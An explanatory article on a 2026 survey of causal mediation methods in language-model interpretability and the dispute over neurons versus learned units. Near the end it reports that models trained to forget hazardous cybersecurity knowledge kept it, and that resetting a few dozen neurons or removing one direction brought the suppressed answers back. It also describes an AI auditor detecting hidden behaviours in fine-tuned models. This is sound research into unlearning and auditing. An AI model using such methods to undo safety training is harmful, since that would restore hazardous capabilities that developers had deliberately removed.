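# "The Quest for the Right Mediator": a survey of causal interpretability and the dispute over its units of analysis

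## What the survey is and how it defines a mediator

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behavior of neural networks by examining their internal parts. Most recent work in the field concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to each possible next word. A model computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate calculation. A researcher who wants to explain an output must first decide whether to examine a whole layer, a single number within it, or a pattern spread over many numbers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, is a survey that sorts the field by this decision.

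First author Aaron Mueller of Boston University and twelve coauthors published the survey in March 2026 in the journal *Computational Linguistics* (volume 52, number 1, pages 331 to 378). Seven of the coauthors work at Northeastern University: David Bau, Millicent Li, Koyena Pal, Nikhil Prakash, Can Rager, Arnab Sen Sharma and Eric Todd. The other five are Jannik Brinkmann of the University of Mannheim, Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic, Aruna Sankaranarayanan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jiuding Sun of Stanford University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel.

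An earlier version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) had circulated as a preprint since August 2024, with the subtitle "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability". The journal subtitle is "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis" (NLP is natural language processing). The scope narrowed from neural networks in general to language models, although the authors expect most of the methods to carry over to other networks. The largest substantive change is a new section 2.1, which lists three goals that an interpretability study can have and the criteria for success under each. In the preprint, the authors left criteria to the closing discussion and mainly asked for units that are easier to understand with less computation. In the journal version, they present the criteria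 first and judge each kind of unit against them.

"The Quest for the Right Mediator" argues that the type of component under study determines what kinds of findings are possible. Its opening example is a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The output is the same either way, but a model that relies on the toxicity concept is much more likely to behave well on new requests. A study whose units are too coarse to separate the two concepts cannot determine which one the model uses. Finer units also have drawbacks, however, and the survey concludes that no unit is best for every goal.

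### Causal mediation

The survey's method comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical tools for finding how a cause produces its effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) explained the idea with a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect passes through it.

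The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between giving it and withholding it, with patients free to take aspirin as they like. The direct effect is the change in recovery when each patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change when each patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it, so any change must come from the aspirin.

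Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient benefits from taking the drug in the ordinary way.

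In medicine these quantities are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural networks do not have this problem. An experimenter can run the same input any number of times and set any internal value during each run.

In a network, a mediator is a part, or a quantity computed from several parts, through which the input affects the output. The number or list of numbers that a part produces on a given input is its activation. An intervention sets a mediator to a value it would not have taken on this input and reruns the rest of the network from there. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect (IE) of a mediator Z as

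IE = m(Z = z | X = x) − m(do(Z = z′) | X = x)

Here x is the input, z is the value Z takes on x in an ordinary run, and z′ is the value that replaces it. The quantity m is the number the researcher has chosen to track, usually one computed from the output probabilities. The "do" marks a value the researcher sets.

The survey's example is subject-verb agreement. The input is "The key", the alternative input is "The keys", and m is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that after "The key" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.02, so m is 0.28. After "The keys", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.25, so m is −0.22. One neuron, meaning a single coordinate of an activation vector (here, a layer's output), has an activation of 2.0 on "The key" and −1.0 on "The keys". The experimenter runs "The key" again, replaces the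 2.0 with −1.0, and lets the later layers recompute. The probabilities become 0.22 and 0.06, so m falls to 0.16. By the formula, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12.

The survey's formula subtracts the value after the intervention from the value before it, but its diagram of the same quantity subtracts in the opposite order and would give −0.12. The diagram matches Pearl, who measured change from the untreated state. The order doesn't affect the argument, but readers comparing effects across papers need to check which order each paper uses.

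The total effect of changing "The key" to "The keys" is −0.22 − 0.28 = −0.50. We can't use this total to identify which components are responsible, because calculating it doesn't isolate any of them. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter feeds in "The keys" but holds the neuron at 2.0. If m is then −0.12, the direct effect is −0.12 − 0.28 = −0.40, so most of the influence of the noun's grammatical number on the verb bypasses this neuron. The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.52, which differs slightly from the total, as expected in a network whose parts interact.

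In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Mueller was joint first author. The team generated 300 sentence openings for each of six grammatical structures, switched the subject between singular and plural, and measured the indirect effect of each neuron separately. They found that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. An accuracy score on the same sentences would not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

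### What to put in a mediator's place

The result also depends on the replacement value z′. In the example above, z′ came from a second input that differs from the first in one respect. The main alternative is ablation, which is meant to remove a mediator's information, for instance by setting the mediator to zero or to its average over many inputs. The two methods can pick out different components, as an example with three imaginary neurons shows. The input is "The key", the numbers are again invented, and the effects are calculated with the survey's formula.

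| Neuron | Activation on "The key" | Activation on "The keys" | Effect of swapping in the "The keys" value | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which varies with grammatical number | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| B, active for the word "key" in either form | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C, active only for plural nouns | 0 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0 |

Neuron B corresponds to a case in the survey's Appendix A, a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well make "is" less probable relative to "are" in a sentence about a dog, but we learn nothing general about agreement from it. Swapping does not detect this neuron, because its value is the same in singular and plural. Mueller and colleagues accordingly describe swapped-in values as high in precision but low in recall, and ablation as high in recall but low in precision. Ablation can still miss neurons, such as neuron C.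 This neuron is already at zero on "The key", so setting it to zero changes nothing, although its activation would matter a good deal if the noun were plural. Replacing its value with its average over many sentences would reveal its effect.

Swapping requires pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one respect. Writing them is manageable for singular and plural, but it is much less clear how to do so for a concept with many values. Zero is also a doubtful baseline because a neuron's usual activation may be far from it, so the later layers would receive values that never occurred in training. The average is safer in this respect. Some researchers instead use the activation from one randomly chosen input, and others add random noise to the natural value, which finds components that have any influence at all, whatever its meaning. A compromise is to learn one intervention for a whole class of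 inputs, such as toxic ones. It works on any member of the class, but it requires labeled data and may rely on accidental features of the labels.

Two teams can therefore study the same neurons in the same model and produce different lists. "The Quest for the Right Mediator" acknowledges this in an appendix, since its subject is the choice of mediator. This qualifies the survey's thesis, because the unit of analysis is only one of the things that limit what a study can find.

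### From reading weights to intervening

The survey's history of the field begins in 1986, when some networks were small enough to understand completely. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training procedure that made multi-layer networks popular and examined what its networks had learned. One network detected whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle, using only two hidden units (units between input and output). Each hidden unit gave mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so its total input from a symmetrical row was zero. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so every other row gave a nonzero total. A symmetrical row therefore left both hidden units off, which turned the output unit on.

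A second network learned 100 of 104 facts about relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, and got the remaining four right. Its weights showed that one hidden unit distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Mueller and colleagues call the paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability.

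Over the next two decades, researchers automated this kind of reading. Some pruned a network until a person could follow it, while others wrote algorithms that converted a trained network into a set of rules or a decision tree. These methods failed as networks grew, because a larger network can encode more rules, and past a certain size a person could no longer easily follow the extracted rules.

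Visualization became more common in the 2000s. Researchers plotted activations and later drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. These methods were fast, and they still worked after 2012, when the field moved from small purpose-built networks to large shared ones. Researchers could use the pictures to form hypotheses about what a network represents, but not to test them.

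Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. They performed far better than their predecessors, but nobody could explain why, and researchers turned to probes. A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations, for example to tell from one layer whether the subject of a sentence is singular. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the problems with this method. Researchers often had no good baseline, and probes can decode information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. A more serious problem is that the probe is trained separately from the network, so high accuracy shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

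*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes can find information that a network does not need for its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from these networks almost as well as from networks trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. For the simplest design, accuracy was 82.2 percent with the restricted data and 82.4 percent with the unrestricted data, where guessing gives 50. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors with which the networks started. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy for that design from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. The networks were older and simpler than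 transformers, but the result is enough to show that finding a property with a probe does not establish that the network needs it for its task.

Interventions avoid that inference because they change the activation and observe the output. The first such studies appeared in 2017 and 2018, while probing was still at its height, and some combined the two. Giulianelli and colleagues, for instance, trained a probe and then used it to decide how to alter a network's activations. Probing also continued afterwards. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still divides research on syntax into probing and causal analysis, and repeats the objection that probing fails to verify causal impact. The survey's sequence is therefore neater than the actual history. It is also an account by participants, since Belinkov co-wrote both the critique of probes and the study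 that popularized their successor.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

That study was *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, published in 2020 by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues. They gave GPT-2 openings such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The ratio was about 0.14 for this opening and rose to about 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". They measured effects as relative changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the text and set one component to the value it would have had with "man".

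They tested neurons in the word vectors and in the layers' output vectors on their main dataset, which combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 examples. They tested attention heads, the transformer components that move information between word positions, on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming".

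On the professions data, the average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was only 0.12 in a small version with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The indirect effects were concentrated in a few places. In small GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two middle layers. Changing about 4 percent of neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and most of these neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer.

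In the longer version of their paper, Vig and colleagues noted that many heads reduce the effect, so the ten heads match only a net effect, which some of the other heads increase and others reduce. The location of the important neurons also depended on the contrast. When the authors replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the important neurons were spread over all layers. The direct and indirect effects summed to roughly the total, which surprised the authors in such a non-linear system.

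The study was influential because its procedure gives every neuron or head a causal score for a particular behavior, without a prior guess about where to look. The procedure requires a finite list of candidates, and much of the later argument over mediators concerns units for which no such list exists.

### Kinds of mediator, and what they are for

Mueller and colleagues sort mediators into families, from coarse to fine:

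- Full layers and submodules: the whole vector that a layer puts out, or that one of its two blocks does. These are the attention block, made up of the heads, and the MLP block, which processes each word position separately.
- Neurons and attention heads, alone or in sets. A neuron here may be a coordinate of a layer's or block's output, or a unit inside the MLP block.
- Directions and subspaces. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, treated as one unit, and a subspace is a set of several directions.
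- Non-linear units: features that no weighted sum of neurons captures, such as one encoded in the length of a vector whatever its direction.

Layers, neurons and attention heads are part of the network's architecture. Finding directions and subspaces usually requires an additional learning procedure, which may introduce its own errors. These units are attractive because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

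"The Quest for the Right Mediator" sets out four criteria for a mediator, whatever the purpose. Sparsity means using as little of the network as possible, and generality means covering the widest range of data. Selectivity means accounting for the behavior in question and as little else as possible. Faithfulness means that an explanation, run in place of the full network, should reproduce what the network does. The aim is the best available trade-off among the four, excluding the trivial solution of calling the entire network one mediator. Researchers often test faithfulness and increasingly test sparsity, but they rarely test generality because it requires carefully chosen unfamiliar examples. Hardly anyone measures selectivity. Researchers usually assume that it follows from faithfulness and sparsity, but according to the survey this still needs verification.

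How much each criterion matters depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to explain a behavior needs all four and also human understandability, which nobody yet knows how to measure reliably. If that researcher has ample computing power and no strong prior hypothesis, the authors recommend starting with directions found without supervision, for example by sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained modules that rewrite an activation vector as a few active features.

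Understandability matters less when the goal is to verify a hypothesis about a mechanism, because the hypothesis already supplies the interpretation. Faithfulness takes a modified form, which the authors call counterfactual faithfulness. When the experimenter intervenes on one part of the supposed mechanism, the model's output should change as the hypothesis predicts. For this kind of work, the authors favor subspaces of several dimensions.

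The remaining goal is localization and editing, which means finding the part of a model that governs some ability, often in order to change it. Someone who edits a model doesn't need to understand that part and should judge the edit mainly by performance on the task. Sparsity and generality still matter, because retraining every parameter may produce the desired change but may also cause unwanted ones or fail on unfamiliar inputs. "The Quest for the Right Mediator" considers neurons, attention heads or even full layers potentially sufficient for this goal.

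## The case for the network's own parts: layers, neurons and attention heads

Layers, neurons and attention heads exist before anyone studies the network, which gives them several advantages over learned units. A researcher can list them all and score each one without extra training, as Vig and colleagues did with GPT-2. Intervening on one of them changes a number that the model itself computes, while a learned module only approximates the model and leaves part of each activation unexplained. Their locations are also fixed, so anyone who downloads the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can find neuron 2760 in layer 28 and repeat an experiment on it.

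A full layer, however, is too coarse for most explanations. A transformer layer passes on one vector for each word position, and later layers receive nothing else. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on "The key" and replaces layer 10's output at every position with the values from "The keys". The rest of the computation, including the final output, is then the same as in an ordinary run on "The keys", so the indirect effect of layer 10 equals the total effect of changing the input. The same holds for layers 11 and 20, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the layers.

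Swapping the vector at a single position is more informative. Suppose a sentence opens with "The key to the cabinets". If swapping the vector at "key" changes the verb only in early layers, and swapping the vector at "cabinets" changes it only in late layers, then the layers in between have moved the grammatical number of "key" to the end of the phrase. Someone editing a model often needs no more detail than this. Mueller and colleagues give the example of LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen layers.

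### The cost of testing every part

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an output vector of 4,096 coordinates. If we count those coordinates as neurons, the model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 neurons and 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads. An exhaustive search intervenes on each one and reruns the model, which takes 132,096 runs for one pair of inputs and about 39.6 million for 300 pairs. At an assumed 100 runs per second, searching all 300 pairs would take about four and a half days, or 51 minutes for the heads alone. Testing each word position separately multiplies these figures by the length of the sentence.

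Attribution patching replaces almost all of these runs with a gradient, the slope of the output measure m with respect to each activation. If a mediator has the value z on the original input and z′ on the alternative, a straight-line approximation around z gives

m(do(Z = z′)) ≈ m(Z = z) + (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂Z

Subtracting this from m(Z = z) gives the indirect effect:

IE ≈ (z − z′) · ∂m/∂Z

For each pair, two ordinary runs give z and z′ for every part of the network, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives every slope. The 300 pairs therefore need 600 forward runs and 300 backward passes instead of 39.6 million runs. An attention head outputs a vector, so its score is the sum of these products over the vector's coordinates.

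The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line between the two values. The neuron in the earlier agreement example went from 2.0 to −1.0 and had a true indirect effect of 0.12. A slope of 0.04 at 2.0 would give the right answer, since 3.0 × 0.04 = 0.12. But if m has levelled off around 2.0 and the slope there is only 0.01, the estimate is 0.03, and the researcher may discard a neuron that matters. If the slope is 0.10 at 2.0 and flattens out further down, the estimate is 0.30, which is too high. For attention heads, the estimate is prone to being too low, because a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one word hardly responds to small changes, although a full swap might redirect it completely.

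A common precaution is to use the gradient only to choose candidates, then run real interventions on the few hundred with the highest scores. Another is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between z′ and z. With enough points, and one neuron moved at a time, the average gives the exact indirect effect, but moving each neuron separately would bring back the computation that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

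### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The main objection to neurons is that they are hard to understand, and the computation they require is a lesser one. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and reported a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

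The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions lie 120 degrees apart. A concept present at strength 1 then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. The network can tolerate this interference if the concepts rarely occur together. At least two of the three directions must involve both neurons, so the neurons look polysemantic.

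Polysemanticity is an observation, though, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, as the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A commenter there imagined a neuron that tracks entropy, becoming more active when a system warms up and also when two gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic because the two events would seem unrelated.

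If superposition is the cause, researchers need to test groups of neurons, and the list of candidates becomes unmanageable. The 131,072 neurons form about 8.6 billion pairs and 375 trillion triples. Another of the survey's criticisms is that when an experimenter removes one attention head, others may take over its work, which makes the measured effect smaller than the head's contribution in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 in 2023, in sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

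Intervening on one component at a time can miss causes even when no other component changes its behavior to compensate, as backup heads do. Mueller described this problem in a separate 2024 paper, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suppose that components A and B are each sufficient for a behavior m, so that m = min(1, A + B), and that both are 1 on the original input and 0 on the alternative. Setting either one to 0 leaves m at 1 because the other is still active. Each therefore has an indirect effect of zero, and gradient estimates of these effects are also zero, although setting both components to 0 removes the behavior entirely.

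The general remedy is to intervene on sets of components, which means testing those billions of pairs. Two methods that need less computation work in this case. The researcher can start from the alternative input, where m is 0, and restore one component at a time. Restoring either A or B alone brings m to 1. The researcher can also use integrated gradients, moving A and B together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 afterwards, so each component scores 0.5. Restoring single components fails, however, when the behavior needs any two of three components. Removing one leaves the two that the behavior needs, and restoring one is not enough, so all three score zero in both directions.

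None of this is unique to native parts, since two sparse features can also each be sufficient on their own. But it weakens the claim that a complete list of neurons allows a complete search. Mueller and colleagues note that they don't recommend neurons or attention heads in any of their worked scenarios.

### Neurons against sparse features on subject-verb agreement

Some of the evidence for that verdict came from a 2025 study by Marks, a coauthor of the survey, and colleagues. They looked for the small sets of units, called circuits, that account for subject-verb agreement. Circuits of sparse features, the units of a sparse autoencoder, were smaller than circuits of neurons that were equally faithful to the model.

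In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and traced much of the difference to which numbers counted as neurons. An MLP block expands its input vector, applies a non-linear function to each expanded coordinate separately, and compresses the result. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates after compression, while Arora and colleagues used the activations just before it, 14,336 per layer or about 459,000 in all. Each compressed coordinate is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations in its layer, so it may well mix several meanings. The coordinates inside the block are better candidates for units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

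The benchmark has four sentence types, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each. The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form, before it converts scores to probabilities. Arora and colleagues ranked the units by attribution score on the training pairs, kept the top k as the circuit C, and set all other units of the same kind to their averages. They calculated faithfulness as

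faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ the model with all those units averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. As a second test they averaged out the circuit itself and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should fall to 0.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits of coordinates in the blocks' outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse features. The team closed the remaining gap by switching the attribution method to RelP, which calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the network. The copy replaces each non-linear step with multiplication by the factor that step applied on the current input. Attention weights, for example, stay fixed. This makes the gradients less noisy, and RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten that the team used for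 integrated gradients. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which the team ran on the original model, not the copy.

This is good evidence that the earlier comparison put neurons at a disadvantage, but it covers short sentences written to a template and a contrast with only two values. The count also treats the same neuron at two word positions as two units. The result doesn't support the case for attention heads, because Arora and colleagues tested coordinates of the attention output, not whole heads. Their second task went beyond grammar and asked the model to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

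Superposition may also affect the two kinds of neuron differently. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output, but not inside the MLP blocks. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression far more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors presents this as a current belief, supported partly by work on toy models.

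### Whether people can understand the neurons

A small faithful circuit is of limited use for explanation if nobody can say what its neurons do. The interpretability company Goodfire addressed this in two publications. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its early evidence of superposition. Cammarata had worked on the image model in which researchers first described superposition, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination back out. With ordinary changes to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

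For language models, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves in Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model, have one main job. About 7 percent more have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In Cammarata's view, many apparent mixtures grew out of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and concedes that the 90 percent depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Both points are in dispute, so the figure alone can't settle much.

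*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word and put the simulated values in the neuron's place. This reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing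 the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Critics have mainly questioned how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Goodfire had also left out one expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's model needs from 7.8 percent to 12 percent, or to about 18 percent under Goodfire's own selection rule.

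These numbers make it unlikely that anyone could follow everything a large model does on a single token by reading its neurons one at a time. They don't contradict the 200-neuron result from Arora and colleagues, who asked only what separates "is" from "are" while the rest of the model stays at its average or runs as usual.

The choice of texts is another weak point. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. In the survey's terms, this is a demand for generality, which matters because interpretability is supposed to help with behavior that nobody has anticipated.

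### Neurons judged by what they write

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines how this vector affects the model's answer, whereas earlier work had mostly examined which inputs activate the neuron. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

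In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. But a neuron can pass the first test and still serve unrelated topics on different occasions. The John neuron passes because both questions have the same answer word, yet removing it to erase knowledge of hacking tools could also damage knowledge of the Gospel. The readings also depend on the J-lens, which translates a vector into words by averaging gradients over many word positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, and they have built a version that discards most of them.

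Facts were spread over many neurons, as critics of the neuron as a unit of analysis had said. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 of the 18 facts. But the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. When the researchers intervened on those that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez.

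The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. In an auditing test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 examined 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviors, three times each. According to 新智元, it identified the behavior in 40 percent of audits when it saw only the models' outputs, and in 61 percent when it could also amplify the changes that fine-tuning had made. Adding neuron readings raised this by 14 points, to 75 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, with access to the training descriptions.

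The post's last experiment concerns localization, the goal for which the survey allows neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability each model assigned to their full text, ignoring the answer letters. In 14 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model could answer before the training. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place. For two of the forgetting methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers instead removed a single direction from the models' activations, which raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

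## The case for learned mediators: directions, subspaces and sparse features

Nothing forces a network to give each concept a neuron of its own, and the case for learned units starts from this fact. Mueller and colleagues write a direction as

d = α · hᵢ + β · hⱼ + … + b

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two neurons. The weights α and β and the optional constant b are not part of the network, so a researcher has to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model on the network's activations. The researcher can't try every possible weight because there are infinitely many.

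A toy network shows what a direction can isolate. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe one that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the inputs are (0, 1) and we want to change only the network's record of the first input, using values from a run on (1, 1). Swapping h₁ raises the sum from 0.60 to 1.54, and swapping h₂ raises it to 0.94, so the answer stays "false" either way. But the direction d = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, apart from rounding. Moving the activations along it until d is 1 gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the answer becomes "true". The network does keep the first input as a separate quantity, although neither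 neuron holds it alone.

### Probes, differences in means and concept erasure

The cheapest way to find a direction is to collect texts with and without a concept and subtract the average activations:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

A linear probe uses the same labels but trains w so that h · w, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, predicts whether the concept is present. In both cases w contains one weight per neuron. Adding a multiple of w to the activations may steer the model toward the concept.

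Either procedure can find a concept that the network does not use, as the earlier experiments with tense showed. For example, we could add a third neuron to the toy network that copies the first input but has a weight of zero in the sum. A probe on this neuron would predict the first input perfectly, yet changing the neuron would never change the answer. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with an intervention along its direction, to see whether the indirect effect differs from zero.

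Concept erasure is another causal check. If w has length 1, replacing h with h − (h · w)w removes the activation's component along w. Other directions may still carry the concept, so the researcher trains a new probe, removes its direction, and repeats until linear probes fail. LEACE, a method from 2023, provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept. If the model behaves the same after erasure, it probably didn't rely on the concept, unless it uses a non-linear encoding that survived. A change in behavior is harder to interpret, because erasure also removes whatever else varies along the same directions.

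Mueller and colleagues treat probes as a less precise way to verify hypotheses when data are limited. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether a model represents truthfulness as an independent concept. With labeled statements, the researcher can train a probe on each layer. If the researcher can also write pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness, Mueller and colleagues recommend learning a subspace from interventions instead.

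### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher using a probe has to name the concept in advance, and may name the wrong one. One team looked for a representation of black and white pieces in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Another team later found that the model represents "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", with the color each refers to switching every turn.

A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor a guess. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

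f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize, in a common version,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with only a few of them. Neither term rewards features that people can understand or that affect the model's output. Researchers hope that a sparse description of the activations will also use the network's own concepts. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards.

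The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, shows how this can work. If the encoder has learned the three directions and the constants are zero, it computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5 when only the first concept is present. ReLU removes the two negative values, which are interference, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. When the first two concepts occur together, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder rebuilds the vector at only half its original length. The method therefore depends on concepts being sparse, so that they rarely occur together.

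The autoencoder reduces an infinite set of directions to a finite list, which researchers can rank by indirect effect. This helps most when they have no strong hypothesis, which is when Mueller and colleagues recommend using an autoencoder. Training one can take more than a day on a high-end chip, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and researchers may need to train a new autoencoder if they fine-tune the model.

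### Removing gender from a job classifier

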